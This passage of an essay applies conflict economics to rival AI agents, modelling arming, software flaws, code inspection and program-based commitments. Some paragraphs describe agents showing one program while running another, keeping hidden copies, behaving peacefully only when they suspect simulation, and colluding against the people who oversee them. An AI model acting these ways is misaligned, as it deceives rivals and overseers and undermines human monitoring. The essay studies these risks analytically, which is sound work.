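One of their models concerns zero days, which are software flaws that an attacker knows about and the defender does not. Suppose a system has N flaws, and each unit of effort finds one of them at random. The attacker finds A flaws, the defender finds and patches D, and neither side's discoveries affect the other's. As long as A and D are no larger than N, the attacker can expect to hold this many usable flaws:

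S = A × (N − D) / N

With ten flaws and one unit of effort on each side, the attacker expects 0.9 usable flaws. With five units each, it expects 2.5. With eight each, it expects 1.6, and with ten each it expects none, because the defender has patched every flaw. More effort on both sides therefore helps the attacker at first, while the defender's coverage still has large gaps, and later helps the defender as those gaps close.

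Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern in a model of invasion, where a larger army can eventually cover a whole border. But in missile defence, they think more missiles on both sides will probably keep favouring the attacker, since interceptors sometimes miss and a defender can't fill the sky with them.

In the software model, once a defender has found all ten flaws, further effort by either side is useless, however rich they become. But under the ratio form, arming grows in proportion to wealth without limit. The limit in the software model holds only if nobody introduces new flaws. In practice every update can add some, so a defender has to find flaws faster than its own programmers or AI create them.

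Better AI tools work like extra effort on both sides, so their effect depends on how much of the system the defenders already cover. Attackers and defenders who use these tools could also find the same flaws more often than human searchers do. That would favour the defender, who can patch any flaw that both sides find. In 2019, Garfinkel and Dafoe judged the short-run effect of automation ambiguous, but thought defence would win in the long run if the tools could find most flaws.

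The transition could still be harmful. *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* (Bressler, Trager and Dafoe, 2024) models two states that choose how much to arm and whether to attack. States do best when defence has a large advantage, because a few arms are enough to deter an attack. They do worse when offence has a large advantage, since war is likely, though the wars are small and quick. They do worst between these two extremes, where deterrence requires heavy arming and the wars that happen are large. If software conflict resembles this model, a shift from strong offence to strong defence would increase arming before reducing it.

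### When research changes the function

European armies entered the First World War without realising how much machine guns and barbed wire had shifted the odds in favour of defence. For AI agents, research into ways of shifting the odds could be part of the rivalry, with each side trying to improve its own chances of winning with a given quantity of arms.

A fixed function can handle some of this. Suppose a party's strength is the quantity of its arms multiplied by their quality, and it has to pay for both. A party with 30 units to spend does best by putting 15 into each, which gives a strength of 225. With 60 units, its best strength is 900. Doubling the spending quadruples the strength, so the contest behaves as if m were 2 rather than 1, and each party spends 67 instead of 50. Routine research therefore increases spending on arms, but it doesn't invalidate the model.

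The model works less well when research produces unpredictable breakthroughs. An agent choosing its arms would then not know which contest function will apply when it needs them, and two agents might disagree about it.

### Tools that can be copied or stolen

Only one soldier can use a rifle at a time, but an attacker can run a working attack program on a thousand machines for little more than the price of the computing. The attacker's main expense is developing the first copy, and a rival that steals the program gets most of its value without that expense.

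Theft weakens the incentive to arm. Suppose each side manages to copy a fraction c of the other's tools, so that party 1's effective arms are G₁ + cG₂. Putting this into the baseline model with m = 1 gives

G = (1 − c)R / 2

If each side steals half of what the other builds, arming falls from 50 to 25, and if each steals everything, it falls to zero. Agents would probably respond by putting resources into secrecy or switching to arms that are harder to steal, such as computing power. Both responses would restore some of the advantage of arming, so the formula overstates the saving.

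*Dynamics of Military Conflict* (Beckmann and Reimer, 2014) treats forces as a stock that wears out at a steady rate, which suits tanks and ships. An attack program doesn't wear out, but it can suddenly become worthless if the other side patches the flaw it relies on, so its owner may want to use it before that happens. Copying and theft could thus reduce arming while making a fight more likely.

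### Rivals that share a weakness

If two agents use the same model or the same operating system, a flaw in one is likely to be a flaw in the other. The agent that finds the flaw first can patch its own copy and attack the rival's. A large stockpile of other weapons may then matter little.

The ratio form exactly describes a simple version of such a race. If each side's chance of finding the flaw in the next hour is proportional to its search effort, party 1 finds it first with probability G₁/(G₁ + G₂). This is the ratio form with m = 1, where G now stands for search effort instead of weapons. Jia and colleagues report a proof that patent races and research tournaments are equivalent to contests of this type, under certain conditions on the prize and the effort.

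A software company might also be looking for the same flaw, to patch it for everyone. If it searches as hard as an agent with s units would, the contest function becomes the one that allows a draw. If a draw leaves both sides with what they produced, each arms with (R − s)/2, so a company whose search is worth 20 units would reduce each agent's arming from 50 to 40. Patching has this effect only if both agents install the patch, and only for flaws the company can fix. The company might struggle to fix a weakness in how a model learned its goals.

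The race model also assumes that the agent that finds the flaw first wins everything. A rival that keeps backup copies out of the attacker's reach could survive the attack, so the prize would be smaller.

### Computing power that can change sides

In the baseline model, each party divides its endowment only once, so the model leaves out any later shift of resources between production and conflict. AI agents can make such shifts quickly. Chips that serve customers in the morning can search a rival's software for flaws in the afternoon, whereas a tank factory takes months to convert to making tractors, or back again.

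If agents can switch resources from production to arms quickly and can see each other switching, they may not need to arm in advance. Suppose each keeps all 100 units in production while they negotiate. If talks failed, each would move 50 units into arms and, with a surviving share of φ = 0.8, could expect 40 from the war. That payoff is the threat point, and because it is the same for both, they can settle on 100 each. Measured arming is zero, but both agents bargain knowing that each could arm with 50 units.

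The saving disappears if one side can switch unnoticed. An unarmed agent would then lose everything to a single unit of arms, so each would want standing defences. The amount each needs rises from close to zero with plenty of warning to 50 with none. Chips that serve both purposes also make inspection harder, since an inspector who counted only dedicated weapons would find none in either case.

Low military spending is therefore weak evidence of lasting peace between two AI agents. Spending could be low because neither agent has much to gain from arming, or because both can arm within an hour.

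### Uncertainty and disagreement about decisiveness

Nobody knows m for software conflict, including the agents who would have to choose how much to arm. If the agents are equally unsure about m, this need not complicate the prediction much. The result below extends the baseline model and does not come from the published work on it.

Suppose two identical, risk-neutral parties assign the same probabilities to the possible values of m, and write M for the average. When both have the same arms, each has an even chance of winning whatever m turns out to be, so uncertainty leaves the expected cost of an extra unit unchanged at ½. The unit raises party 1's chance by m/(4G), which on average is M/(4G). The baseline condition therefore holds with M in place of m, which gives

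G = MR / (M + 1)

Arming and expected goods depend only on M, the average of m. If m is equally likely to be ¼ or 4, M is 2.125, so each party puts 68 units into arms and expects 32 units of goods.

If they had learned m before arming, they would have armed with 20 in one case and 80 in the other, and each would have expected 50 units of goods on average. Because neither knows m, each expects 18 fewer units. Public research on how decisive software attacks are could therefore reduce arming on average, even though it would increase arming if it found that they are very decisive.

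The formula fails if the possible values of m are too far apart. When m is equally likely to be 0.1 or 7.9, it predicts that both parties arm with 80 and expect 20. But if one party cut its arms to 1, it could expect about 23, because arms would barely affect the outcome if m turned out to be 0.1. The formula also doesn't cover parties that differ in productivity, because they would choose unequal arms and their odds would depend on m.

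Disagreement about m has very different effects. Beckmann and Reimer note that the standard model predicts settlement as long as the parties have consistent expectations, can make commitments and bear each other no malice. Suppose party 1 is sure that m is 4, party 2 is sure that it is ¼, and each knows the other's belief but keeps its own. Solving both parties' conditions gives about 38 units of arms for party 1 and 19 for party 2, leaving 143 units of goods.

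Party 1 believes that a two-to-one lead is decisive and puts its chance of winning at 93 per cent. Party 2 believes that arms hardly matter and puts its own chance at 46 per cent. If φ is 0.8, a war would leave 114 of the 143 units, of which party 1 expects 107 and party 2 expects 52. These expectations add up to 159, which is more than the 143 units they could divide peacefully, so no division satisfies both, and they fight.

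These two parties spend 57 units in total on arms, less than half the 136 spent by the pair who were equally unsure. But they go to war, whereas the equally unsure pair would settle. Showing each other their arsenals would not help, because neither is hiding anything about its strength. They could test their weapons on a system they both trust, but the rival would learn from each test which flaw to patch.

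## Would reading each other's code remove the reason to arm?

Reading each other's code could prevent wars that start because one agent knows something the other doesn't, such as its own strength or the terms it would accept. It is less likely to help when agents disagree about how decisive arms are, because they can end up at war even if neither hides anything. The models give much less reason to expect that reading code would reduce arming, and in some cases arming goes up.

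### A war that inspection prevents

Suppose agents A and B bargain over goods worth 100, and a war would cost each of them 10. B's chance of winning is equally likely to be 0.7 or 0.4, and only B knows which. A makes a single offer, and if B rejects it, they fight.

A strong B expects 70 − 10 = 60 from a war, and a weak B expects 40 − 10 = 30. A therefore has two offers worth considering, 60 and 30.

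| A offers B | If B is strong | If B is weak | A expects on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | B accepts, A keeps 40 | B accepts, A keeps 40 | 40 |
| 30 | B fights, A expects 20 | B accepts, A keeps 70 | 45 |

A's best offer is 30, so war follows half the time. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) describes this as a trade-off between the gains from demanding more and the risk that the other side refuses. If q is the probability that B is weak, offering 30 gives A an average of 20 + 50q, so A makes that offer whenever q is above 0.4.

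B can't solve the problem by saying it is strong, since a weak B would say the same. But if A could read B's strength from its code, it would offer 60 to a strong B and 30 to a weak one, and they would never fight. A's expected payoff would rise from 45 to 55. B would gain nothing, because each offer only matches what B could expect from a war. To get B's cooperation, A might have to share the gain, for example by adding 5 to each offer. A would then expect 50, and B would get 65 or 35.

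### The arms that remain

B's chance of winning depends on how well armed each side is. If decisiveness is m = 1 and A has 30 units of arms, B has a 0.7 chance with 70 units and a 0.4 chance with 20. Inspection shows A which of these arsenals B has, but by then both sides have already spent resources on arms. In the baseline model of Garfinkel and Skaperdas, rivals do this even when neither has a secret.

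Arming can also create secrets where there were none. Meirowitz and Sartori (2008), in *Strategic Uncertainty as a Cause of War*, studied states that start with no private information, invest in arms and then bargain. Across a large class of models, they found that states have an incentive to keep each other guessing about their arms, even though this creates a risk of war. They use this to explain why states spend so much on secrecy and often disagree about who is stronger.

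In a variation on the example, A has 30 units of arms and expects B to buy 25 from its own resources. A war would then be worth about 35 to B before subtracting the cost of the arms, so A offers 35. But if A can't see B's arms, B can buy none, save the 25 units and still collect the 35. A would foresee this and offer less. If A offered nothing, though, B could secretly buy the 25 units, fight, and come out about 10 ahead after paying for them. B therefore does best to be unpredictable about how much it arms, and A sometimes offers too little to prevent a war.

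If A could see B's arms instead of guessing, B would buy about 25 units, because that maximizes A's offer minus the cost of the arms. Under secrecy, B sometimes buys less and never has a reason to buy more, since 25 is also the best amount for a B that is certain to fight. Inspection thus prevents the war but raises B's average arming. This calculation holds A's arms fixed at 30, so it shows only that the effect is possible.

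Seeing each other's arms does not always prevent war either. *Strategic Militarization, Deterrence and Wars* (Jackson and Morelli, 2007) models two countries that choose their arms at the same time, observe each other's choice and then decide whether to attack. If war is very costly, they stay at peace. If it costs very little, they fight even when evenly matched, to avoid the cost of arming in future. If the cost is in between, war has some chance of breaking out in every period.

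Two countries can't stay at peace with matching arms, because either could save money by arming slightly less without making a costly war worthwhile for the other. So each country chooses unpredictably among three kinds of arsenal. "Doves" arm lightly and are sometimes attacked, "hawks" arm heavily and sometimes attack, and "deterrents" arm just enough to deter hawks. War breaks out when a hawk meets a dove, and by the time the dove sees the hawk's arsenal, it is too late to respond.

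Jackson and Morelli also let the countries negotiate a binding peace after they have armed. As negotiation becomes more likely to succeed, peace becomes more common overall, but the countries may arm more to improve their bargaining positions. The extra arming can outweigh the benefit of fewer wars.

Differences in timing explain why openness does more to prevent war in other models. Jackson and Morelli contrast their results with a 1993 model by Powell, in which states take turns to adjust their arms and never fight. Debs and Monteiro (2013), in *Known Unknowns*, similarly find that peace prevails when a state's decision to invest in arms is perfectly transparent, because the threat of preventive war deters any large and rapid build-up. If the investment might go undetected, the state's rival may strike without conclusive evidence of it. An AI agent would therefore need to watch its rival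 continuously if the rival could rewrite its software or move its chips to a new task within an hour, because a single reading of the rival's code would soon be out of date.

Wärneryd found that openness about the prize can raise arming too. Suppose two agents compete for a fixed prize that is equally likely to be worth 20 or 180, with m = 1. If both know its value, each spends a quarter of it on arms, so they spend a combined 10 or 90, an average of 50. If only one knows, the other always spends 20. The informed agent spends nothing when the prize is small and 40 when it is large, so the average total is 40. Showing the uninformed agent what the prize is worth would increase average arming by a quarter.

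### Why a strong agent might refuse inspection

A well-known argument in economics suggests that agents would reveal their strength voluntarily. Grossman and Milgrom developed it for firms that sell goods. As *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) summarises it, consumers assume the worst about a firm that doesn't disclose its product's quality, so firms have an overriding incentive to disclose it.

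The same reasoning applies to bargaining over arms. Suppose B's chance of winning a war could be 0.7, 0.6, 0.5 or 0.4, and B can prove which it is. If it is 0.7, B gains by proving it, because A will then make a better offer. A therefore knows that a silent B has at most a 0.6 chance, which gives B a reason to prove its strength at 0.6 too. This continues until B stays silent only if its chance is 0.4, so A learns B's strength either way. Economists call this process unravelling. If it works, the ability to prove one's strength is enough to prevent wars caused by secrecy about it.

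Unravelling can fail if some agents are unable to prove their strength. Suppose B from the earlier example has a 70 per cent chance of being strong and a 30 per cent chance of being weak. A would then offer 60 to everyone, and there would be no war. Now suppose half of the strong agents become able to prove their strength, and do so. Among the agents that stay silent, the chance of being weak rises from 30 per cent to about 46 per cent, which is enough for A to gamble on an offer of 30. The strong agents that can't prove their strength then fight, so the risk of war rises from zero to 35 per cent. Clifton similarly warns in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* that perfect disclosure might eliminate such conflicts while small improvements in disclosure make them worse.

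Unravelling can also fail because inspection exposes weaknesses as well as strength. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) describes two countries on the verge of war, one of which has a weak point in one of two places. Inspectors who assess that country's army will also learn where the weak point is.

Suppose that if A makes a surprise attack on the right place, A gains 8 and B loses 15, and that if A attacks the wrong place, A loses 12. A won't guess, because at even odds it would lose 2 on average. If a strong B lets A inspect it, B gets a settlement of 65 but then loses 15 to the surprise attack, which leaves it with 50. B refuses, because it can expect 60 from fighting with its secret intact. Since strong agents now refuse too, refusal no longer shows that an agent is weak. A goes back to offering 30, and war again follows half the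 time.

B could also close the weak point before the inspectors arrive, so preparing for inspection would require some arming. B would spend up to 5 units on this, the difference between a settlement of 65 and a war worth 60.

Clifton notes that unravelling would still work if B could reveal its strength without revealing its weak point, but that this may be hard. It may be especially hard for software, because the code that shows what an agent can do also contains its flaws. Knowing a rival's defence plan helps an attacker even if the plan is good. In *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026) proved that in almost all zero-sum games, anyone who knows the defender's best strategy can compute the attacker's best strategy in a way that is easy to speed up with many processors. Without that knowledge, the problem is probably much harder to speed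 up this way.

Governments face the same tension. An arms control treaty needs enough transparency to show compliance, but the same transparency can reveal information that helps an attacker. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), a paper on the race to build superintelligence, cites Coe and Vaynman's argument that this tension is a primary cause of failure in arms control. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) points out that inspectors in an AI data centre could learn which hardware it uses and how that hardware is vulnerable.

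*The Manhattan Trap* is pessimistic about arms control for AI in general, because military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart and the technology will spread through both. The more closely the two are integrated, the more an inspection of one reveals about the other. The paper is more optimistic about limits on superintelligence alone. Countries could keep the computers that train such systems away from those that run military AI, so inspections would reveal less about the military systems. Two AI agents could separate their systems in the same way, but they would have to give up some of the flexibility that makes general-purpose chips useful.

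### Showing only what a bargain needs

DiGiovanni and Clifton propose that an agent should reveal its secrets only to a rival that has committed not to misuse them. Each agent submits a device, in practice a program, that can read the other agents' devices. The device determines who may see its owner's private information and what its owner will then do. In the example, B's device would reveal both its strength and its weak point, but only if A's device commits A to giving B 65 if B is strong or 35 if B is weak, and to leaving the weak point alone. If A submits any other device, B reveals nothing and fights.

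They prove that devices like these can support any outcome that is feasible and individually rational. An outcome is feasible if some joint plan produces it, and the plan may depend on everyone's private information and on a shared random signal. An outcome is individually rational when each agent, knowing only its own secrets, expects at least as much as it could get if the others punished it as harshly as possible while keeping their secrets from it. The settlement of 65 or 35 meets both conditions, and everyone expects 5 more than they would without inspection.

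An earlier theorem, published by Forges in 2013, also required that no agent could gain by lying about its private information. The settlement in the example fails this requirement, because a weak B would claim to be strong and collect 65. DiGiovanni and Clifton can drop the requirement because their devices verify what agents tell them, on the assumption that an agent can withhold information but can't fake it.

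The theorem shows that a peaceful equilibrium exists, but it doesn't show that the agents will choose it or agree on how to divide the savings. In its proof, each device cooperates only with an exact list of partner devices. DiGiovanni and Clifton also construct a more flexible program that can work with others as long as they behave in the right way, but a cheat can exploit it slightly. If the largest possible payoff is 100 and the program cooperates unconditionally 1 per cent of the time, a cheat can gain at most about 2.

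The theorem takes each side's strength as given. The settlement gives a strong B 30 units more than a weak B, so an agent that expects to make such a deal still has a reason to arm beforehand. Conditional disclosure would remove that reason only if it came with a binding limit on arms.

An agent that shares all its code may also reveal its secrets before the other side has committed to anything. One remedy is a modular design that keeps the code for strategy separate from the private information. Another is for each agent to put a copy of itself in the same sealed box, where the copies can read each other's full code but can't act on the outside world. The copies work out what both sides' devices would do and report only that. If a copy tries to send out information that the other agent's device has refused to disclose, the box deletes its contents.

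In the example, A would receive the terms of the settlement without learning where B's weak point is. A could still infer something about B's strength from the terms, since only a strong B gets 65. Although DiGiovanni and Clifton stress that the box needs no mediator, because the agents and their copies make all the decisions, both sides must still trust the box.

Schlegel and Sun (2025), in *Conditional Recall*, suggest a similar arrangement in which the inspector forgets what it saw. In their example, two countries send generals to inspect all of each other's weapons, including the secret ones. The generals negotiate a settlement based on who would win a war, then take a pill that erases what they learned. Without the pill, neither country would show its secret weapons, because the other could break off the talks and use the knowledge in the war.

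No such pill exists for people, but an operator can do something close to this with software by deleting a running copy of a language model together with everything it has read. It is hard to prove that nobody kept another copy. Schlegel and Sun propose using trusted execution environments, which are protected areas of a chip that hide programs and data even from the computer's owner. On recent Nvidia chips, this protection slows programs by less than 7 per cent. But researchers have broken into such environments, for example by timing a chip's memory cache. Schlegel and Sun describe their war example in words and don't model how much the two countries would have armed beforehand.

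### Is the code shown the code that runs?

All of these schemes depend on each agent running the code it shows its rival. An agent could show a peaceful program and run a different one, which DiGiovanni and Clifton name as an obstacle to their proposal. A trusted execution environment partly solves this, because it can produce a cryptographic proof of which code it is running. But the proof covers only that chip, so it can't rule out other copies of the agent, a hidden data centre or a plan to replace the program later. Both sides would also have to trust the chip's manufacturer, which may be based in one side's territory. As with a merger, the risk of hidden copies is a reason to keep some arms.

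Even if the code is genuine, a rival still has to work out an agent's goals and commitments from the learned numbers in a neural network. DiGiovanni and Clifton doubted in 2023 that agents trained by different developers could understand each other's commitments unless the developers had planned for it. Interpretability research, which tries to work out what those numbers represent, would have to make the goals and commitments readable.

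Work from 2025 and 2026 still treats this question as open. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) objects that revealing source code may be impractical for agents, and that their ways of making commitments may be incompatible. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) notes that even programs that cooperate by proving facts about each other can fail because of how the code is written. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti et al., 2026) observes that agents in most practical settings have only partial access to one another. An agent may be able to query another model without seeing its weights, or may know only its model family.

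A rough reading could still be useful. In the original example, suppose A can tell whether B is strong or weak with 90 per cent accuracy. A would then offer 60 if B looked strong and 30 if B looked weak. They would fight only if B was strong and A mistook it for weak, so the risk of war would fall from 50 per cent to 5 per cent. With 55 per cent accuracy, inspection would change nothing, because there would be a 45 per cent chance that B was weak even when it looked strong, and A would still offer 30. Inspection would affect A's offer only if it was right more than 60 per cent of the time, and a rival with something to hide would try to keep the accuracy below that.

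Predicting a complex agent may also take a lot of computation. Clifton suggests that an agent's willingness to fight could depend on so many factors that others could learn it only by simulating the agent in many hypothetical situations. In the example, inspection raises A's expected payoff by 10, so if running the simulations would reduce its payoff by more than that, A would rather risk a war. A simulated agent might also realise it is in a simulation and behave peacefully for that reason. DiGiovanni and Clifton had to guard against this even in their simple programs, by hiding from each program how deep in a chain of simulations it is running.

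Future agents may find new ways around these problems, but they may also find new ways to deceive each other. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* predicts that as systems become more capable, the incentive to keep secrets will limit information sharing more than technical constraints do. Clifton warns that early AI agents might be able to start a destructive conflict well before they can read a rival's code or build successors that are easier to read. Designing a transparent successor could also take so long that an agent falls behind a rival that doesn't try to build one.

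Developers may have their own reasons to keep agents from reading each other's code. Duclaux and colleagues modelled programs that each receive only a probability distribution over what the other program might be. In their experiments with the Prisoner's Dilemma, more transparency allowed more cooperation, and cooperation spread further when the more successful programs became more common over time. But cooperation in their model represents collusion between AI agents against the people who oversee them. A developer that relies on one AI to report another's misbehaviour might therefore want the two to know as little about each other as possible, even if this makes it harder for them to settle a conflict.

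## Can binding commitments take the place of arms?

In the baseline model, each of two parties puts 50 of its 100 units of resources into arms, because neither can commit to not arming. Agents would not face this problem if they could make binding commitments, meaning promises that they can't later abandon and that others can verify. How much less they would arm depends on what they promise.

### What the promise has to cover

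The most obvious commitment is a promise not to fight. But the parties still have to divide the goods, and if they do so by each side's odds of winning, each still puts 50 into arms, so the promise saves only what a war would have destroyed.

Arming falls if arms count for less in the division. Standard bargaining theory predicts that the parties will split the gain from peace equally, so that each gets what it could expect from a war plus half of what the war would have destroyed. Garfinkel and Skaperdas show that party 1's share of the goods is then

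φp₁ + (1 − φ)/2

where p₁ is again its chance of winning and φ the surviving share. If φ is 0.5, arms decide how the parties divide half of the goods, and they split the other half evenly. An extra unit of arms now raises party 1's share by only φ times as much as before, so the condition for the amount of arming becomes

φ × (m / 4G) × 2(R − G) = ½

which gives

G = φmR / (φm + 1)

With R = 100, m = 1 and φ = 0.5, each party puts 33 units into arms instead of 50 and ends up with 67 units of goods. Under this rule, the parties arm less when war is more destructive. If φ were 0.1, each would put only 9 units into arms, but a war would destroy nine-tenths of everything.

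Other bargaining rules give even less weight to what each side could win by fighting, known as its threat point. Garfinkel and Skaperdas describe a comparison of three rules in a richer model, where the parties armed less when the rule depended less on threat points. They suggest that norms against making threats could therefore reduce arming even without a government. A developer could build such a norm into how an agent bargains.

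But a rule that ignores arms completely is hard to keep. Suppose two unarmed parties have agreed to split everything equally, and φ is 0.8. If one of them secretly buys one unit of arms and attacks, it wins the war and keeps 159 units of goods, compared with about 100 under an equal split. The rule holds without further commitment only if war destroys at least half of the goods. Otherwise the parties can reduce arming to zero only if they make a commitment that covers the arms themselves before they arm.

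| What the parties commit to | Arming by each (φ = 0.8) | Arming by each (φ = 0.5) | Goods each expects (φ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, and they fight | 50 | 50 | 25 |
| Peace, with goods divided by the odds of winning | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Peace, with the gain split equally | 44 | 33 | 67 |
| No arms, and an equal split | 0 | 0 | 100 |

One party can't achieve this alone. If party 1 gave up its arms unconditionally, party 2 could take everything with a single unit. Party 1 could instead announce a binding commitment to some other fixed amount, but its best choice is 50, which it would have chosen without the commitment. Each party needs a conditional commitment, in which it stays unarmed only if the other is bound to do the same.

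Conditional commitments can contradict each other. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) gives the example of two shops that each advertise a product at $500 and promise to undercut any competitor by $50. No pair of prices can satisfy both advertisements. Two agents that were each bound to hold ten more units of arms than the other would have the same problem. Kalai and colleagues propose making each commitment depend on the other commitment itself, such as the text of the advertisement, rather than on the action that results from it.

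### A program that disarms for its own copy

Software can make binding commitments because one program can read another's code. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz proposed a game in which each player submits a program that reads the other player's program before choosing an action. A program equilibrium is a pair of programs such that neither player would gain by submitting a different one. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) traces the basic idea to work by McAfee in 1984 and Howard in 1988.

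Suppose each agent gives a program control of all its resources. If the rival's program is identical to its own, the program stays unarmed and takes half of the goods. Otherwise, it arms with 50. The program only has to compare two pieces of text, so it never needs to predict what the rival will do.

If both parties submit this program, the texts match, neither arms, and each gets 100 units of goods. If party 1 submits anything else, party 2's program arms with 50. Party 1's best reply, as in the baseline model, is to arm with 50 too, which leaves it with 50 units of goods instead of 100. The same is true for party 2, so the pair of programs is an equilibrium. The parties reach it in a single encounter, without a court or concern for reputation.

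This program is fragile because it requires the other agent's program to be an exact copy. If one developer renames a variable or adds a blank line, the texts no longer match and both agents arm with 50, even though the two programs still follow the same rule. Developers who write their programs separately will almost never produce the same text. They could agree on one text in advance, but every later update would have to reach both agents at the same moment.

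### Programs that accept other programs

Later constructions depend on what the rival's program does instead of how its developer wrote it. In a simple example, each agent can either stay unarmed or arm with 50. An agent that arms gets 150 instead of 100 if its rival is unarmed, and 50 instead of 0 if its rival is armed. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each agent does better by arming whatever its rival does, but both are better off if neither arms than if both do.

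Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, proposed a program that simulates its rival. With a small probability, say 1 per cent, it stays unarmed without running the rival's program. Otherwise it runs that program and copies whatever the rival's program does against it. If both agents submit programs like this, each simulation starts another, but every step has a 1 per cent chance of ending the chain, so the chain averages about 100 steps. The last program in the chain always stays unarmed, and every program before it copies that choice. A rival that always arms would face an armed opponent 99 per cent of the time and could expect a payoff of about 51, compared with 100 for cooperating.

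A different approach uses mathematical proof. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) assumes unlimited computing resources and describes programs that cooperate with rivals whose code differs from their own, but never with a rival that defects. In *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) analysed programs that search only for proofs up to a certain length. Applied to arming, their main example is a program that arms unless it finds a proof that its rival will stay unarmed against it. No rival can exploit this program, as long as the program's proof system proves only true statements.

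If two copies of this program face each other, each searches for a proof that the other will stay unarmed, and stays unarmed itself only if it finds one. Both searches succeed provided that the length limit is high enough, so both copies stay unarmed. When Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science students and academics what would happen, around 95 per cent guessed that the search would fail.

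The reason is Löb's theorem, a result in logic under which any system that can prove "if X is provable, then X is true" can also prove X. Here, X is the statement "both programs stay unarmed". One can show from the code alone that if a short enough proof of X exists, both programs will find it and stay unarmed, which makes X true. Critch and colleagues use a version of the theorem that limits the length of proofs, so a short enough proof of X does exist. Both programs find it, and neither agent arms.

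The same logic can also lead both agents to arm. A program with the opposite default stays unarmed unless it finds a proof that its rival will arm. Two copies of this program both arm, even though the default looks friendlier, because "both programs arm" is now the statement that becomes true if they can prove it. Critch and colleagues warn that institutions that cooperate only because they don't understand each other could begin to defect once they open themselves to inspection. AI agents with this default could go from no arms to 50 units each because they had learned to read each other's code.

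Agents can cooperate without agreeing on a method in advance. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* shows that Oesterheld's program cooperates with the proof-based ones. Agents can also cooperate without being certain that the rival will. In a variant that Critch and colleagues describe, each program looks for a proof that the rival will cooperate with at least some probability q. If it finds one, it cooperates with probability q. With q at 95 per cent, both stay unarmed at least 90 per cent of the time.

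Searching through every possible proof would take far too long, but an agent could supply a proof with its code, and checking a proof is much quicker than finding one. A bigger limitation is that these programs reward only cooperation they can verify. A peaceful rival whose code was too tangled to verify would face 50 units of arms. The programs are also hard to predict, even for specialists. Critch and colleagues couldn't work out what happens when their cautious program meets the friendlier one. Duclaux and colleagues later settled the question with a computer-checked proof.

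### The range of outcomes that commitments allow

For any game with two players and a finite number of actions, Kalai and colleagues constructed a set of conditional commitments that can sustain every feasible and individually rational outcome. The theorem on conditional disclosure has the same two conditions, but here the players have no secrets, so individual rationality means only that each player gets at least its floor, which is the most it could secure if the other player did everything possible to hold it down. Kalai and colleagues call this a folk theorem because it resembles a long-known result about games that players repeat many times, although theirs needs only one round.

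The commitments are voluntary, so a player can refuse to make one and play the original game. The other side's commitment can't depend on what that player privately intends to do. Kalai and colleagues compare the arrangement to a divorce in which each spouse may hire a lawyer. Flexible lawyers cooperate with other flexible lawyers and are aggressive towards everyone else, so both spouses do best by hiring a flexible one.

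To apply the theorem to arming, we need each agent's floor. The worst party 2 can do to party 1, short of starting a war that destroys goods, is to put all 100 of its units into arms. Party 1's best reply is to put about 41 units into arms, which gives it a 29 per cent chance of winning the 59 units of goods it still produces, so its floor is about 17. Two unarmed agents produce 200 units between them, so commitments can sustain any division that gives each agent more than 17, such as an equal split or 180 for one and 20 for the other.

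The very unequal divisions depend on harsh threats. To make party 1 accept 20, party 2's program must be set to put all its resources into arms if party 1 refuses. Carrying out this threat would leave party 2 with about 41, whereas it could get about 59 by arming more moderately. Without binding commitments, party 1 could therefore refuse and expect party 2 to back down, but a program that can't back down makes the threat credible.

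The theorem doesn't imply that the agents will disarm. Duclaux and colleagues point out that any equilibrium of the original game in which nobody randomises is also a program equilibrium. If both agents submit programs that always arm with 50, neither gains by changing its program. Commitments can even sustain more arming than the baseline. Suppose that each program arms with 80 if the rival's program is identical and with 100 if it isn't. Each agent ends up with 20 units of goods, but changing its program would leave it with 17 at most. Neither agent would want this outcome, but they could escape it only by changing their programs together.

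Commitment thus lets agents avoid waste, but they still have to choose the same outcome from an enormous range. Kalai and colleagues compare this to an estate agent's office full of different contracts, where a sale goes through only if buyer and seller sign the same one. They think people usually manage this by talking first. Talking should also help AI agents avoid outcomes that are bad for both, but it may not settle who gets 120 and who gets 80.

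Binding commitments fully solve the problem of bargaining over something that can't be divided. Suppose two agents want the same data centre and can't split it. A lottery would be fair, but Clifton points out that without a commitment the loser has no reason to accept the result. Programs can bind both agents to the result, and nobody else has to run the lottery. Each agent secretly picks 1 or 2. If the numbers match, the first agent gets the data centre, and if they differ, the second one does. An agent that picks at random has an even chance of winning whatever the other does.

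Each agent must choose before seeing the other's choice. Kalai and colleagues suggest that each could publish a large number that is the product of either two or three primes. The other agent can't tell how many primes were used, but the agent that built the number can prove it later by revealing the factors. Shared lotteries also matter for Oesterheld's approach. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* proves that programs that only simulate each other can't reach all the outcomes in Tennenholtz's folk theorem unless they have access to the same random numbers.

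### Who enforces the code?

In all these models, a submitted program runs as written and controls everything its owner has. Code alone can't guarantee either condition. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) notes that social scientists sometimes use "institution" for whatever makes a conditional commitment binding. Courts do this for companies. For software, it would be the hardware that runs the program and whoever controls it.

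If each agent runs its program on its own machines, its owner can replace the program after the rival has read it. Schlegel and Sun raise this problem about program equilibrium in general. If a third party runs both programs, that party may have interests of its own. Schlegel and Sun cite Akbarpour and Li, who found that many standard auction designs fail when the auctioneer can profit from what it knows. A cloud company that hosted the programs of two rival agents would be in a similar position, because it would have very valuable information to sell.

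An owner could also leave the program unchanged and arm with undeclared resources. This risk, like that of hidden copies after a merger, is a reason to keep some arms. Extending the baseline model can give a rough estimate of how many, but this extension does not come from the published work.

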